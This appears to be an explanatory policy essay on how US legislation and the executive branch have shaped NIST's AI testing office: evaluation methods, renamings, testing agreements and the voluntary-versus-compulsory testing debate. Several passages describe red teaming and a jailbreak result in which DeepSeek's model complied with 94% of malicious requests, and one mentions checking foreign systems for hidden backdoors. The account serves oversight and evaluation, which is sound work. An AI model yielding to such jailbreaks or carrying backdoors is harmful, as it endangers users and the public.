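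The arithmetic above supports sceptics who argue that the NAIRR is too small to matter for training frontier models, the most advanced at any given time. But much useful research doesn't involve training one. H.R. 2385 would have the NAIRR offer access to finished models through a programming interface, which would let a small team look for flaws in a system it could never have built. The team's findings would depend on how much of the model the company let it see.

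Security remains a worry because a resource open to tens of thousands of people is hard to police. The bill bars anyone who works for, or is authorized to act for, the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It requires NSF to enforce the ban, sets a requirement for minimum security standards and requires the operator to audit research for safety and security problems. Because the ban is based on ties to those governments rather than nationality, a Chinese student at an American university could still apply. NSF would have to find the few applicants who hide such ties, and an office with a legal minimum of three staff would struggle to do that alone. The risk is probably lowest for small allocations of computing, which anyone can rent cheaply, and highest for the protected data in the secure zone.

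## What role did it give NIST and the AI Safety Institute, and what became of it?

The Task Force wanted better ways to test AI systems and voluntary standards based on those tests, and it expected NIST to help with both. It asked for nothing for the AI Safety Institute, the NIST office that was already testing advanced models. The office has since changed its name twice and taken on more work, but it still has no statute authorizing it and only a small budget.

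### Why tests of AI are hard to trust

The research chapter covers three ways of evaluating an AI system. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score a system. In red teaming, outsiders probe a system for flaws, for example by trying to get it to give dangerous instructions. Monitoring means watching how a system behaves once people are using it.

The Task Force thought all three lacked rigorous methods. Two red teams can find different flaws in the same model because they have no agreed procedure for what to try or when to stop. Developers run benchmarks under different conditions, so their scores are hard to compare. Laboratory tests can also miss the context in which people use a system. A chatbot may do well on medical exam questions and still give bad advice to a patient who describes the symptoms badly.

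The Task Force recommended research on evaluation, followed by voluntary standards for particular uses. The research has to come first because a standard based on a poor test would lead more people to use that test.

NIST has since worked on how to compare models. NIST AI 800-3, a report from early 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the much larger set of similar questions that the benchmark is supposed to represent. If one model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and another answers 168, the second is better on those 200 questions. But if the questions are a random sample of a larger set, each score has a margin of error of a little over five percentage points, and the four-point lead could easily be luck.

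The researchers proposed a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty together with each AI system's ability. This can narrow the margin of error, but it requires extra assumptions. It doesn't help if the questions don't represent real use well.

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that their questions can end up in developers' training data. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, grades models on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, Bennet (2026) reported in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*.

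Context is harder to account for. In November 2026 NIST's testing office published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI.) Uplift is the difference an AI system makes to what a person can do. Researchers typically give one group the system and another only ordinary tools, then compare how well they do the same task. These trials are a better guide to actual danger than quiz scores, but they are slow and expensive, and their results can go out of date when a better model appears. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

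### Standards, China and the Huawei example

Industry leads the setting of standards in the United States, while NIST contributes measurements and staff and coordinates the government's part. The Task Force pointed readers to the government's standards strategy for emerging technology and to a separate strategy from ANSI.

Standards can be worth a lot of money because a company whose method becomes the international standard has a head start on its competitors and may collect patent royalties from them. The Task Force worried about China, where the government takes a much larger part in standards work and encourages companies to press national positions abroad. It also worried that the US government could damage its own position while trying to counter China, and its report gives Huawei as an example.

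In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on a list of businesses that cannot receive controlled American technology without a licence. Huawei was a major participant in the bodies that write telecoms standards. At their meetings, engineers explain technical proposals to one another, and American companies couldn't tell whether doing this in front of Huawei's staff counted as an illegal export. Some held back, which left Huawei with fewer American competitors in the discussion. The department issued a rule in June 2020 allowing companies to share certain technology for standards work, and broadened it in 2022.

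The example is good evidence that vague restrictions can backfire, but weaker evidence against export controls in general, since a clear exemption from the start would have avoided most of the trouble.

The administration has since given the testing office a more combative mandate. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office is to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The Task Force had defended a process that decides standards on technical merit. An announced aim of dominance gives other delegations a reason to distrust American proposals, although every country pursues its own interests in international standards bodies and American engineers can still win on merit.

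### The risk framework and federal systems

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as Congress had ordered in the 2020 AI law. The framework divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wants software to warn of sepsis, for instance, would first decide who is responsible for it. The hospital would then identify which patients the software affects and what happens when it is wrong, measure its error rates on the hospital's own records, and decide whether those errors are acceptable and when to switch the software off.

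NIST doesn't certify anyone for following the framework or set an acceptable error rate. This makes the framework usable in almost any industry, but it also means a company can claim to follow it without having changed much.

Other authorities can give the framework legal weight, however. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a possible defence if they substantially comply with the framework. The White House has also tried to change the framework's content, telling NIST in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

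In its chapter on government use of AI, the Task Force recommended supporting NIST in developing guidelines for federal AI systems. In computer security, NIST already writes standards that other federal agencies must follow by law. Similar rules for AI would also affect many private companies, which would have to meet them to sell to the government. The recommendation could therefore make NIST's work binding in one large market without making NIST a regulator.

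### Two sentences on the AI Safety Institute

The research chapter describes the AI Safety Institute in two sentences. None of the chapter's 12 recommendations is for Congress to codify or fund the institute.

In 2024 a Senate committee had already approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorized the AI Safety Institute. The House Science Committee had approved Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a similar centre at NIST under another name. That October, more than 60 companies and other organizations asked Congress to authorize the institute before the end of the year.

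The Task Force's policy of not endorsing bills explains part of the omission. Politics probably explains some of it too, since the institute was a Biden administration project and Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, had just won the election. Neither supporters nor opponents of a permanent institute can cite the report as backing for their position.

### A new name and a narrower mission

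In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its purpose. He complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre became industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Its evaluations focus on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden backdoors in foreign systems and argues against foreign rules that it considers burdensome to American companies.

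In a March 2026 update for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. Three were about other countries: encouraging the adoption of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. The other two were spreading AI through the US economy and deploying it securely.

The testing changed less than the mission. The institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their models before and after release. In 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also cover testing before and after release, according to Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. CDO Magazine reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the centre had renegotiated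 its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity that asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is enough to run automated benchmarks but tight for an uplift trial, in which researchers recruit people and watch them work.

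The centre has also used expertise from industry. In October 2026 Scale, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the first from the company's partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such partnerships give a small office more capacity, but Scale is not fully independent of the companies whose models it tests, since Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of it in 2025.

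### Testing Chinese models

The centre published its first large evaluation of a Chinese developer, DeepSeek, in autumn 2025. It found that DeepSeek's models performed worse than the best American ones, especially in software and cybersecurity tasks. The gap in security was wider. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

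The centre has also assessed GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released on 16 June 2026. Both companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the centre can run the models on its own machines without asking permission.

These evaluations are useful to anyone choosing a model, and other researchers can repeat the tests on models with published weights. But the centre has a stake in the results, because its mission is both to promote American AI and to compare it with the competition. The DeepSeek figures are specific enough to check, which is a better safeguard than a promise of neutrality. The centre could make its evaluations more credible by publishing equally detailed results on American models.

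### How it became a centre for "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must use the new term on websites and in reports, correspondence and other non-statutory documents, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

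The order almost certainly led to the office's current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The day after Trump signed it, NIST edited its main web page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*. Reuters was using the new name by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but NIST used a longer name that keeps the old acronym, CAISI, with one extra letter.

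The centre's duties hardly changed with the name. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order applies "super intelligence" to whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, and exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. The name therefore doesn't limit the centre to testing systems that surpass people. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. Giella reported that Ted Lieu, the Task Force's Democratic co-chair, has said that from next year Congress will use the term only for models that come close to real superintelligence.

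A change in who runs the centre may matter more. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. The move could give the testers more influence over policy, but it would also bring them closer to the president's advisers, and NIST's reputation depends on keeping its measurements independent of politics.

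### The bills that would make it permanent

The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026, on the same day as the CREATE AI Act. The bill would set the centre's duties in law and authorize $20 million a year. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it.

Even the $20 million would be modest compared with the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work and has had about £66 million a year. The president's 2027 request might bring the centre close to the bill's figure without a new law. He asked for $17 million more for NIST's AI work, most of it intended for the centre.

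The stronger reason for a statute is stability, since the office has had three names in about three years. But a law could lock in duties that suit today's models but not later ones.

Members are also working on other AI bills, including Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act and the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted. The Great American AI Act would override state AI laws for three years, which makes it much more contentious than a bill about a testing office. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and H.R. 9363 will expire with this Congress on 3 January.

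### Is voluntary testing enough?

Critics of the arrangement point out that a company can refuse a test, or submit a model and release it whatever the result. The centre can't fine anyone or delay a release. Companies have the most reason to cooperate when they expect good results, and the least when a rival is about to launch a better product. The centre also needs their goodwill to keep its access to their models, which may make it reluctant to publish embarrassing results.

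Defenders of a non-regulatory NIST reply that goodwill makes the tests informative, because engineers are more likely to discuss a model's weaknesses with an agency that can't punish them. The Task Force's account of evaluation is also a reason not to impose strict legal requirements yet. If current tests compare models badly and miss context, a law requiring a passing score could keep useful systems off the market while letting dangerous ones through.

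NIST cannot enforce its findings on buildings, but they can still become binding. After the World Trade Center collapsed in 2001, NIST investigated and recommended changes to building practice. Private code-writing bodies adopted some of these changes, and states and cities put the codes into law. This took years and relied on local governments that already had the power to reject an unsafe building. No federal agency has a comparable general power over AI models.

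Preserving NIST's independence is a good reason not to make it the enforcer, but a much weaker reason to reject compulsory testing, because Congress could require developers to submit their most capable models to NIST and leave any penalties to another agency. Engineers would be less candid with NIST, knowing that the results might reach that agency. For most AI products, that loss of candour probably outweighs the benefit of compulsory testing, and voluntary standards backed by sector regulators seem adequate. For models that could help someone build a weapon or break into critical networks, it is harder to justify letting the developer decide whether to have them tested, especially if it plans to publish the weights, which nobody can recall.

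Neither system would catch everything. The centre finished assessing GLM-5.2 after Z.ai had released it, and an American testing requirement would have been hard to enforce against a company in China.
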